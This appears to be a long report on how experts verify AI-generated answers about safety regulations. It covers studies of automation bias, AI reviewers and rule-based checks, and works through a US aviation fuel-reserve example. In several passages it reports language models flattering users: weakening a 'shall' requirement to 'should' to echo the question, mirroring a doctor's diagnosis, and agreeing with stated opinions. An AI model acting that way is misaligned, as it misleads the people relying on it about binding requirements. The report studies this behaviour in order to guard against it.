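Using another language model as the second checker costs far less than using another engineer. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked language models and two commercial review tools to find them. The errors in the first version were too easy to find, and the models caught nearly all of them. For the final version, Litvak also deleted text, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

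The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors for about 30 cents per paper. The worst, a commercial tool, caught 30. All the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, although Litvak didn't try settings that would have made the runs differ more. A company that asks a model to check its own answer again should therefore expect to catch fewer additional errors than it would with a different model.

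All eleven systems in the ranking missed the same seven errors. If they had missed errors independently, we could multiply their miss rates, and the expected number missed by all eleven would be about 0.015. Litvak describes the systems' errors as only partly correlated, which is true of pairs but understates how much all eleven overlap.

All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked about this, but none of the systems did. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models had to name the passages removed from a document. They did badly even when given both the original and the edited version. Giving an AI reviewer the governing standard along with the draft should help it spot a missing exception, but the AbsenceBench result is a reason not to rely on this.

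Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so we don't know how many of the systems' other comments were correct. Another language model marked the results and Litvak only spot-checked them, so the scores are slightly uncertain. The models date from the first half of 2026, and the ranking will have changed since. My guess is that the omissions will be the more lasting problem.

Older models did far worse in a similar test. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, used two open-weight models, which a company with confidential documents can run on its own machines. Alharbi put 145 errors into 55 machine-learning papers. Each error contradicted something elsewhere in the same paper. With an ordinary request for a review, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. When they were also told to check numbers in the abstract against the results, and claims about charts against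 the charts, they caught 22.2%. With the ordinary request, neither model caught any case where the text reversed the direction of a trend. Half of the reviews written without access to the papers' figures described the figures anyway.

Alharbi also had one of the models act as editor, reading each paper with its pair of reviews and deciding whether to accept it. The editor agreed with the conference's real decisions 60.6% of the time, the same rate as simply averaging the two reviewers' scores, so the extra step added no measurable benefit.

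Less is known about AI review of safety documents. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe or secure enough for its use. An assurance case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The models found some real problems, but they also hallucinated and made comments too general to be useful. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. They scored the models' reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but these scores don't show what share of the defects the models found.

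### A check that follows fixed rules

A deterministic check applies a written rule and gives the same result every time. Fatigue and polished writing don't affect it, but it misses any problem its rules don't cover.

The French company CLEARSY uses such checks on data for the European Train Control System. Trains rely on this data for speed limits, gradients and the positions of balises, the transponders on the track. Mistakes in it can be dangerous. In 2019, a French high-speed train went through a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100, and investigators recommended using testing and formal proof to assess this kind of data.

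*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes how the company has added a language model, Claude, to this work. Claude drafts rules from the specifications in a mathematical notation, and an engineer reviews each one. One rule, for example, requires balises in the same group to be at least five metres apart. A solver then tests every relevant pair in the data and reports any that break the rule. An engineer checks each reported violation before anyone acts on it, because the rule itself may be wrong.

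On a test dataset with planted violations, the team ran 42 rules in about five minutes. The solver found violations of seven rules, each matching a planted one, and no problems with 28. The other seven rules had nothing to check, for example because the track had no loops. The solver reported these separately instead of passing them, which is an advantage over a tool that treats missing evidence as a negative answer. Lecomte and Germain don't give the total number of planted violations, so the catch rate is unknown.

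Coverage is the main limit. The team extracted 147 rules from four specifications and could check only 43 (29%) from the track data. The others depend on things like how the train's computer behaves or what staff do. So far the team has written 22 of the 43, along with 60 rules of its own for good engineering and consistent data. If errors were spread evenly over the 147 rules, which is unlikely, checking all 43 would remove about 15 of 50 errors. A person who missed 10% of the rest would leave 3.5 errors instead of 5. A highly dependent second person would do slightly better, leaving 2.75, but would need 167 hours of work instead of minutes of computer time.

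A wrong rule lets errors through every time. This matters more when a language model has drafted the rule, because a model that misreads a clause could make the same mistake in the data and in the rule that checks it. At CLEARSY, reviewers have caught some bad drafts, but the company hasn't yet published how many. In its main example of the system stopping an AI mistake, a simulator rejected a scenario that Claude had written, because the file lacked two checksums (codes for detecting changes to a file). This is weaker evidence than it first seems, because it doesn't show that the scenario's track data was unsafe.

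Most generated answers are prose, and no solver can decide whether "this design complies" is true. But software can check whether a cited clause exists in the current edition and whether the number in the answer exactly matches the number in the clause, so it would catch a 60 that should be 30.

Fixed rules can even prevent some omissions. The STPA hazard analysis tool described in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) creates four blank entries for every control action, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model has to fill each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip one unnoticed. But if the model leaves out a whole control action at an earlier step, the tool creates no entries for it.

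The tool also checks the finished analysis for faults such as vague wording and references to unverified standards. It won't produce a PDF or send an email until the engineer fixes the errors or writes down a reason for overriding the block. These checks mostly concern form, so a wrong constraint can still pass them.

When Tetteh and colleagues compared the output of several models, their first version showed 100% disagreement because the models had used different names for the same controllers. A reviewer who treats disagreement between models as a warning needs to know that the models disagree about substance.

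### Does a fallible AI still help?

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that people are too quick to dismiss imperfect AI checkers. The paper criticizes a laboratory safety test whose developers judged current models unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that nobody has to use the model alone. If a person finds 80% of hazards, an AI finds 70%, and their misses are unrelated, only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards get past both. Together they find 94%, 14 percentage points more than the person alone.

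The argument depends on people and models failing in different ways, and it has some merit. People can miss a hazard because they are tired on a night shift or have walked past it for months, and neither problem affects a model. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when doctors had AI support.

The usual reply is that people defer to the AI, so their misses stop being unrelated. Radpour grants this and calls it the most dangerous situation, but the calculations leave it out. The British breast-screening study, in which readers' miss rate rose from 29% to 61% for cancers that the AI had failed to mark, allows a rough correction. In THERP's terms the weight is

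*a* = (61 − 29)/(100 − 29) = 45%,

close to the level that the handbook calls high. With this weight, Radpour's person would miss 56% of the hazards that the AI missed, instead of 20%. The pair would then miss 0.3 × 0.56 = 17% of all hazards and find 83%. The gain shrinks from 14 points to 3. With a weight above 58%, the pair would do worse than the person alone.

The calculation is crude, and it assumes that the person accepts every hazard the AI finds. But it suggests that a fallible AI adds more when the human check is weaker, even if people defer to it a good deal. In Radpour's other example, a tired person finds only half of the hazards. With the same 45% weight, that person and the AI would together find 78%, a gain of 28 points.

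The gain also depends on people taking the AI's warnings seriously. False alarms seem to be a bigger problem than Radpour suggests in treating them as mere friction. In Litvak's test, the best system made 512 comments on ten papers to catch its 71 planted errors. Some of the other comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, but someone would have to check them. Checking all 512 at five minutes each would take 43 hours, and a reviewer who gives up halfway will dismiss real errors along with the false alarms.

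## How should an expert check an answer, step by step?

Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for checking AI-generated answers about safety rules. Experiments support parts of the procedure below, and the rest is professional judgement.

Suppose a small US company flies light aeroplanes by day and night, owns a helicopter and has started selling charter flights. Its safety manager is writing the operations manual and asks an AI tool how much spare fuel the company needs for flights under visual flight rules (VFR), which apply when pilots fly by looking outside. The tool answers that they need a 30-minute reserve and cites 14 CFR 91.151. That section exists, and 30 minutes is correct for an aeroplane by day. But eCFR's *Fuel requirements for flight in VFR conditions*, the US government's online text as of 13 August 2026, gives 45 minutes for aeroplanes at night and 20 for rotorcraft,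 such as helicopters. Charter and airline flights have their own rules.

| Step | What it reveals about the fuel answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide how much checking is due | An error could leave an aircraft without fuel, so it needs a full check | Judgement |
| 2. Write down the expected answer | The answer doesn't distinguish day from night | Experiments on other tasks |
| 3. Split the output into claims | It assumes that one figure covers every flight | Judgement |
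| 4. Open the official text | The figure is wrong at night and for helicopters | Indirect, from experiments on automation |
| 5. Check edition, scope, definitions, exceptions and cross-references | Charter flights come under another rule | Judgement |
| 6. Search for what is missing | A separate table covers another type of aircraft | Experiments show the problem, but not that this step solves it |
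| 7. Recompute the numbers | The manual would require too little fuel at night | Experiments on data entry |
| 8. Accept, correct or discard, and record | The answer needs correcting | Judgement |

### Before reading the answer

The manager should decide how much checking an answer needs (step 1) before seeing it, because a tidy answer makes checking seem less necessary. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) classifies uses of language models in safety engineering by the model's autonomy, the impact of its work and how observable the results are. For a single answer, the manager can ask what would happen if it were wrong, and whether anybody would notice in time.

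A rough calculation helps in borderline cases. Suppose that 5% of a tool's answers are still wrong after a quick look, and that another 20 minutes of checking would catch half of those. The expert would then find one error in every 40 answers, or about one per 13 hours of extra checking. That time is well spent on a fuel figure that pilots will follow for years, but not on a quiz in the company newsletter. If the manager only wants to know where to look, it is enough to open the cited section, read it and ignore the rest of the answer.

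Next, the manager writes down the expected answer, or at least the clauses that should matter (step 2). A note such as "part 91, more at night, helicopters differ, look up charter" takes a minute to write, and an answer of "30 minutes" looks incomplete when compared with it.

This step weakens the anchoring effect of a draft and has the best experimental support. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which members of the public in Spain judged defendants from witness statements. In the first, 150 people each judged three cases with the help of a supposed AI system, which was right about the first two and wrong about the third. The wrong advice made people's judgements worse when they saw it before deciding for themselves than when they saw it afterwards. The paper also describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues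 on choosing healthier meals, in which people who decided first did better when the AI was wrong, although they still followed some of its bad advice. None of these people were checking work in their own profession, so the benefit for engineers could be smaller or larger.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't seem to take much longer, and an opinion that the AI hasn't influenced is worth an extra minute or so per case. Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that radiologists who had to make a provisional decision before seeing the AI's output spent no more time than those who didn't. In a randomised trial of 70 clinicians by Koshy, Olson and colleagues, cases took an average of 631 seconds when clinicians saw the AI's opinion first and 688 when they formed their own first, according to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases,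 study finds*. This 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the analysis was limited to participants who had followed the protocol.

### Asking without leading the model

The manager should leave the expected answer out of the question. In the clinicians' trial, the AI often mirrored the doctor's diagnoses when it answered after the doctor, despite instructions to reason independently. Such agreement is very weak evidence that the doctor is right, because the AI is mostly repeating the doctor's own opinion.

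A question can also lead a model by accident. Garigliotti, Johansen and colleagues tested small GPT models in *Shall be machined* on 60 questions about the internal rulebook of the energy company Equinor, where "shall" marks a strict requirement and "should" only a recommendation. One question was "What should engineers do after finishing repairing the leak?" The model also received the relevant passage, which requires the engineer to sign a leak recovery protocol. GPT-5-nano answered that engineers "should" sign it, which turned the requirement into a recommendation.

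The researchers then tried to fix this with better instructions. They gave the model the rulebook's definitions and told it to prioritize the passage and to choose the stricter verb if the question and the passage differed. Of the eight versions they show for this question, six still produced "should" and two produced "must".

Some answers made the opposite error and presented a recommendation as a requirement. Someone asked "Do I need to document my testing practices for my software?", and the passage only recommended it. Six of nine versions began with "Yes", and one of those said the practices "must" be documented. An engineer who relied on that answer would do unnecessary work, which is much less serious than skipping a required signature.

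Garigliotti and colleagues call the weakened obligation frequent, but they don't count how often it happened. They attribute it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour what the user seems to want. A simpler possible explanation is that the model copied the verb from the question, since "should" often expresses a duty in everyday English. In either case, someone who knows the rulebook's definitions will misread the answer.

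Stated opinions have a clearer effect. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, gave three models the same ideas as questions and as statements, on debatable topics such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. Replies to the statements were much more sycophantic, especially when the user sounded convinced. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. *SWAY* (2026) found that that kind of instruction is unreliable and makes some models more sycophantic.

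Newer models still have this problem. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on personal choices such as what to name a cat. Many recent ones agreed less often when the user added "right?" than when the user asked neutrally. But when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", 105 of the 106 agreed more often than when asked neutrally, by 24 percentage points on average. Questions about cat names and debatable opinions have no correct answer, so these experiments can't show how often a model would follow a user's opinion over a clear regulation.

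For the fuel reserve, "I'm planning on 30 minutes, is that enough?" is a bad question because it suggests an answer. "What does 91.151 require?" assumes that 91.151 is the right section, and even a correct reply to it would leave out the charter rule. The manager could instead ask which US rules set the minimum fuel for VFR flights, and how the amount depends on the aircraft, the time of day and the kind of operation. With a rulebook like Equinor's, it also helps to ask what the text requires, recommends or permits, so that the question doesn't favour one of the three.

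### Comparing each claim with the official text

The fuel answer is one short sentence, but it contains at least five claims (step 3):

1. Section 91.151 exists and covers fuel for VFR flights.
2. It contains a 30-minute requirement.
3. The 30 minutes apply to every VFR flight.
4. The section governs all of this company's flights.
5. The text is still in force.

A hurried reader would check the first two, find "30 minutes" in the section and stop. The mistakes are in the third and fourth, which are easy to miss because the answer doesn't state them explicitly.

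Splitting an answer into its claims is especially useful when the answer starts with "yes". One of Equinor's test questions asks whether a contractor's crew can start work after completing the safety training. A tempting answer is "Yes, after they have completed safety training", which includes the claim that the training is enough. That claim is false because the crew must complete both the contractor's and Equinor's training, and somebody must assess, discuss and document the site's hazards.

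The manager then opens the official text for each claim (step 4). Paragraph (a) of section 91.151 requires 30 minutes for aeroplanes by day and 45 at night, and paragraph (b) requires 20 minutes for rotorcraft, so the third claim is false.

The tool's own excerpt might not have shown this. On Rotate Pilot's page *14 CFR 91.151*, the text under the heading "Regulation Text" stops before the paragraph on rotorcraft, though a note identifies it as an excerpt. A tool that retrieved only this text could quote it accurately and still have nothing about the helicopter. In Skitka's experiments, people mostly followed the more reliable of two sources once they had seen both, which is indirect evidence for this step.

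The official legal edition of the Code of Federal Regulations is the printed one, not the online eCFR. The eCFR is good enough for writing a manual, but the company should check the official edition in a legal dispute.

### Edition, scope and exceptions

After finding the right words, the manager still has to check that they are current and apply to the case (step 5). Dates on unofficial copies can be unreliable. CustomsMobile's *VFR*, a copy of the fuel rule for charter flights, gives 10 February 2026 as the date the regulations were last checked and 19 December 2026 as the date the government last revised them. At least one date must be wrong. The wording may be fine, but the manager can't tell from the copy which edition it comes from.

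Scope is the bigger problem in the example. Charter flights come under eCFR's *Part 135*, which covers commuter and on-demand operations, and the VFR fuel rule there is section 135.209. Its figures are also 30, 45 and 20 minutes, so the manager could correct every number in the manual and still cite the wrong rule for half the company's business. The two rules also measure the reserve differently, with section 91.151 using "normal cruising speed" and section 135.209 using "normal cruising fuel consumption".

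Airlines need more fuel. For domestic flights, section 121.639 in eCFR's *Fuel supply* requires enough to reach the destination, continue to the most distant alternate airport if the flight needs one, and then fly for another 45 minutes. An exception allows 30 minutes for daytime VFR flights, but only if the airline has permission for such flights and uses certain aeroplanes outside the transport category. An answer that "30 minutes is enough by day" would therefore be wrong for nearly all airline flights. Separate sections cover jets on many international routes and flights under instrument rules, which let pilots fly without seeing the ground.

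An expert should check definitions even when a word seems obvious. "Night" has a legal definition elsewhere in the US aviation rules, and the manager needs it for a flight that takes off around sunset. Looking up every term would take far too long, so a sensible compromise is to look up the words that decide the result, which here are "night", "rotorcraft" and the term for the kind of operation.

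### Searching for what is missing

Finding a clause that the tool didn't cite takes a separate search (step 6), preferably with its own scheduled time so that checking the draft doesn't use it up. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a search would catch omissions like those that readers missed in the breast-screening study.

One good method is to search the whole rulebook for other sections that mention the cited one. Searching for 91.151 leads to a table in part 194 on powered-lift, aircraft such as tiltrotors that can take off vertically and then fly on wings. Section 91.151 doesn't mention these aircraft. According to the table in the eCFR, a powered-lift aircraft may use the 20-minute reserve if its flight manual shows that it can land vertically anywhere along the route. Otherwise it needs the same reserve as an aeroplane.

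Omissions from the table also matter, because under eCFR's *Applicability*, a rule in part 91 or 135 that refers to a specific category of aircraft doesn't apply to powered-lift unless the tables in part 194 list it. FR Tracker shows that the government has replaced this table since first publishing it, so a tool loaded with the original version would retrieve a genuine but outdated government document.

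Some requirements aren't in the regulations. The FAA's *N 8900.750* (2025) lists a new authorisation, B345, on VFR fuel or energy for powered-lift. It belongs to the specifications that the authority issues to individual operators, so somebody who searched only the regulations would miss it. The company in the example has no powered-lift aircraft and can ignore B345, but it is worth a line in the manager's notes in case the company buys one.

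A second method is to list the facts that could change the answer, such as the aircraft, the time of day, the flight rules, the kind of operation and the country, and check whether a different rule would apply if each one were different. The manager's note from step 2 is a good starting point. No search can prove that nothing is missing, so the manager should decide in advance where to look and write it down. Otherwise, the manager tends to stop searching out of boredom.

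### Recomputing the numbers

Pilots need an amount of fuel, so the manual has to turn minutes into litres. The manager should do the calculation again from the rule and the aircraft's data without looking at the tool's result, and only then compare the two (step 7). Suppose that the aeroplane burns 40 litres an hour. Its reserve is

40 × 30/60 = 20 litres by day and 40 × 45/60 = 30 litres at night.

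A manual that gave 20 litres as the fuel reserve for every flight would leave the pilot a third short at night. If the helicopter burns 60 litres an hour, its 20-minute reserve is also 20 litres. A manager who tested the figure only on the helicopter and on a daytime flight would find it correct both times.

The reserve is also in addition to the fuel for the trip, and section 91.151 requires the pilot to consider wind and forecast weather. If a headwind makes a two-hour night flight 15 minutes longer, the total fuel needed rises from 110 litres to 120, with 90 for the trip and 30 for the reserve.

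The evidence for this step comes from data entry. *Unreliable numbers* cites experiments in which checking by eye left 30 times as many errors as entering the data twice. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* reports that double entry works better whatever the clerk's skill, and whether one person enters the data twice or two people enter it once each. Copying a number is simpler than calculating one, but the same weakness probably affects both, since a wrong number already on the page is easy to read as correct. Recalculating doesn't help if the manager starts from the wrong rule, because someone who believes the night reserve is 30 minutes will get 20 litres every time.

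### Accept, correct or discard

If the errors are few and separate, the manager can correct them from the official text (step 8). If the answer rests on the wrong rule or several claims have failed, it is safer to discard it and write a new one from the notes, because patching a bad draft keeps its structure and any omissions that come with it.

The fuel answer is worth correcting. For flights under part 91, the manual should require enough fuel to reach the first intended landing point, plus 30 minutes for aeroplanes by day, 45 for aeroplanes at night and 20 for the helicopter. Charter flights need a separate entry citing section 135.209.

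The record should contain the question as the manager asked it, the tool and its version, the date of the official text, each claim with its result, the places searched for omissions, and the name of whoever did each part. "Reviewed by J. Smith" isn't enough, since the hospitals with nearly full compliance did almost no independent double checks. Siddique also wants safety assessors to ask whether the engineer or the AI analysed each part of the work first, because the finished document doesn't show it. They can get a reliable answer only if somebody wrote it down at the time.

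For a low-stakes question, one line is enough. If the record takes longer than the check, people will start filling it in without checking.

### When checking takes longer than answering

An expert who answers a question unaided has to find the governing text, check its scope and exceptions, look for other rules, do the calculations and write the answer. A generated answer saves the expert only the work of finding the text and writing the answer.

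Let *F* be the time for finding and writing. Let *A* be the time the tool adds, for writing down an expected answer, asking, splitting the output into claims and opening the citations. If a fraction *e* of the answers is so bad that the expert has to start again, using the tool costs *A* + *e* × *F*. It saves time only if

*e* < 1 − *A*/*F*.

The minutes in this table are invented, and it assumes that 30% of answers are bad enough to discard.

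| | Fuel reserve | Clause with one exception | Scattered clauses in a long specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and writing unaided (*F*) | 2 | 20 | 80 |
| Time added by the tool (*A*) | 5 | 15 | 35 |
| Starting again, on average | 0.6 | 6 | 24 |
| Effect of the tool | 3.6 lost | 1 lost | 21 saved |
| Error rate below which it saves time | none | 25% | 56% |

For the fuel reserve, a manager who knows part 91 should open section 91.151 directly, because even a tool that was never wrong would add three minutes. The tool helps most when the relevant clauses are scattered, but the rail tool performed worst on those questions. If 60% of such answers were bad, the 21-minute saving would become a 3-minute loss.

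The comparison also shows how much time a tool can save without skipping checks. Suppose the remaining checks on the scattered clauses take 40 minutes. Unaided work then takes 120 minutes, and a flawless tool would reduce this to 75, a saving of 38%. Siddique describes managers who cut the time for a safety analysis by 40%, from 40 hours to 24, because an AI can draft it in minutes. For work like this example, the team could meet the new deadline only by skipping checks.

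MedPage Today (2026) reports that in a randomised trial of an AI tool for diagnosing rheumatic diseases, physicians using it spent less time per case and were about as accurate as those working in their usual way. But diagnosing a written case doesn't involve tracing each statement to a clause, so the time saved may not carry over to regulatory work.

A tool can be worth the extra time if it finds a clause the expert would have overlooked. The expert can get this benefit at less risk by answering the question first and then asking the tool what is missing.

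### When not to use the tool

An expert shouldn't act on a generated answer that nobody can check first. This applies if the tool cites a specification that the expert can't open, or if the question is outside the expert's field. Someone who knows nothing about helicopters can't write down an expected answer and wouldn't notice a missing helicopter rule. A pilot with five minutes before departure should use the company's approved procedures instead of asking a chatbot.

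The tool is also a bad choice when the expert's job is to give an independent opinion. An assessor who asks the tool that drafted the document may get the same mistake back and take it for confirmation.

The regulations don't answer some questions. They set a minimum fuel reserve, but they don't settle whether 45 minutes is enough on a winter night when fog could close the only airport within reach. Siddique argues that operational experience and judgement come from seeing how one's predictions turn out, and that giving a model more documents doesn't supply them. The manager can use a tool to find the legal minimum, but should ask people who have flown the route whether it is enough.

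## Which measures help reviewers find more errors?

Reviewers seem to catch more errors when a measure gets them to examine the evidence themselves. Explanations and confidence scores, which only add information to the screen, have a weaker record. People still made many mistakes even with the more successful measures. None of the experiments below involved engineers checking answers about safety rules.

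### Explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), the 13-state study that Stein describes, tested whether explanations help reviewers reject wrong answers by exposing faulty reasoning. In the study, 457 clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease explained why hospital patients were struggling to breathe. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points when it came with explanations. A biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, or 9.1 points with explanations, and that difference of about two points could be due to chance.

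The explanations were images that highlighted what the model had relied on. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some showed the biased model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but this didn't help the clinicians recover. Highlights also added little when the AI's advice was good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding highlights raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant increase.

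Written explanations from language models might work better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a plain answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

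| Format | Model's first answer right | Radiologists' gain over working without AI | Followed a wrong answer that came with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong answers as often as those who saw a plain answer, and part of their advantage came from being shown correct answers more often. The advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong, but it remained in another analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness. The question is still open because these analyses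 disagree and the wrong answers came from only a handful of cases per format.

The result for lists is more worrying for safety work. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so physicians stop considering others. A generated hazard list could likewise lead reviewers to stop looking for hazards it omits.

Explanations can also make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 US adults answered difficult general-knowledge questions with help from a language model. Adding an explanation raised their accuracy from 67% to 78% when the model was right, but lowered it from 22% to 17% when the model was wrong.

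Explanations that contradicted themselves were an exception. One answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. When the AI's answer was wrong, people got 30% of questions right if the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 17% if it was consistent. An engineer can therefore check an explanation for contradictions, but finding none is very weak evidence that the answer is right, because only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contained one.

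### Source links

Links to sources worked better in the same experiment. When answers had no explanation, adding links reduced the share of wrong answers people agreed with from 78% to 68%. Links also made people slightly more likely to accept correct answers.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on at least one in each of the four tasks that offered them. The table shows how often people answered correctly, combining answers with and without explanations.

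| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Links, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one link opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People chose whether to open a source, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. When the model was wrong, even they ended up with the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. People spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

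People click even less in other settings. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references but clicked on only about 12% of them. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people opened a source cited in Google's AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Most were presumably looking something up casually, so an engineer who has to sign the result would probably click more often. But a company shouldn't assume this, especially as its software can record whether anybody opened the cited clause before approving an answer. Such a record can't prove that the reviewer read the clause, but if nobody opened it, the reviewer must have checked the answer some other way or not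 at all.

Showing the evidence next to the answer may get more people to read it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people engaged more with sources that opened within the page. For regulations, the software should show the whole section, not just an excerpt.

### Confidence signals

A reliable confidence score would help reviewers decide where to spend their time, but people can misunderstand what it means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

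Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with confidence labels, percentages and source indicators. The indicators had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy people thought the answers were, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether the indicators help people catch errors. The paper also cites a study in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but led people to reject more correct answers. That may be acceptable in safety work, where questioning a correct answer usually does less harm than missing an error.

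A score can also mislead people who understand it. Suppose that a tool gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful, including 30 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who checks only those 100 and catches every error in them leaves 20 errors. A reviewer who ignores the marks and catches two thirds of the errors in all 1,000 answers leaves 17. If the first reviewer also catches two thirds of the errors in the unmarked answers, about 7 remain. The marks are most useful as a reason for extra checking. Before using them to skip checks, a company would have to measure how often unmarked answers to its own questions are wrong.

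Some tools withhold low-confidence answers. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who treated the same kind of breathing failure. The AI gave a separate prediction for each of three possible causes. In one group, it replaced its wrong predictions with a message deferring to the clinician. The figures from this test cover only the decisions on which the AI would have been wrong or withheld its prediction.

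| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. All the clinicians had confirmed they understood that a withheld prediction meant the AI was giving no opinion. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that either some still took it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or the predictions on the screen came to mind more easily.

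The experiment also tested the AI under more favorable conditions than real use. The researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, which no real tool can do. A tool for compliance reports might similarly answer four questions and withhold an answer to the fifth. The software should list the fifth as unfinished work and prevent approval until someone has answered it, because reviewers may otherwise take the gap to mean that no requirement applies.

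### Deciding first

Making people think before they see or accept the AI's answer has better support. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021), 199 participants tried to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI that was right about 75% of the time. They picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate on a plate and a replacement for it. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, while others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

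When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using it without an obstacle followed it in 64% of their choices, compared with 48% for people with an obstacle. The obstacles raised the share of correct choices on these questions from 8% to 27%. People without any AI got 49% right, so the obstacles reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy. They did not measurably lower average performance across all questions, where people using the AI picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with an obstacle and 56% without one.

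The three obstacles didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a short wait.

Users rated the system's complexity at 2.95 out of 5 when it made them think and 2.64 when it didn't. They also trusted it slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it when it made them think, but these differences could be due to chance. People who trusted the AI more or were keener to use the system did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses between two designs by asking staff which one they prefer could easily pick the one that lets more errors through.

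Reviewers who decide before seeing the tool's answer might also benefit less from good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved physicians' diagnoses when they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. The meal experiment showed no such loss, but a meal is much simpler than a diagnosis. Reviewers who have written down an answer may defend it, so they should have to open the clause whenever they disagree with the tool.

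### Training on real failures

Telling people that a tool makes mistakes isn't enough. The physicians in Qazi's trial had taken a course on language models and still followed bad advice. Stein reports that in aviation, training reduces but doesn't eliminate automation bias, and that it works better when operators practise with deliberate failures than when they only hear that failures are possible.

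In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned, but they still didn't check everything they should have. With so few people, the study is weak evidence about how many wrong diagnoses this training would prevent.

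Experience with decision-support tools may also help. Among the clinicians whose AI withheld predictions, those who had used such tools at work regained all the accuracy they lost to wrong predictions, while those who hadn't regained only a quarter of it. But the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people, so experience with the tools may not be the reason.

A company has plenty of material for this kind of training, since every test of a tool produces wrong answers with known corrections. Reviewers could decide whether each answer in a mix of right and wrong ones is correct before seeing the clause that shows the right answer. Some of the wrong answers should leave out an exception, because practice on false clause numbers mostly teaches people to look up clause numbers.

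### Accountability

Whether accountability helps depends on what people are accountable for. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students using an automated aid showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they had to answer for their speed. Stein adds that personal accountability made people less likely to miss events or follow wrong instructions, while mere compliance with a procedure didn't offer the same protection.

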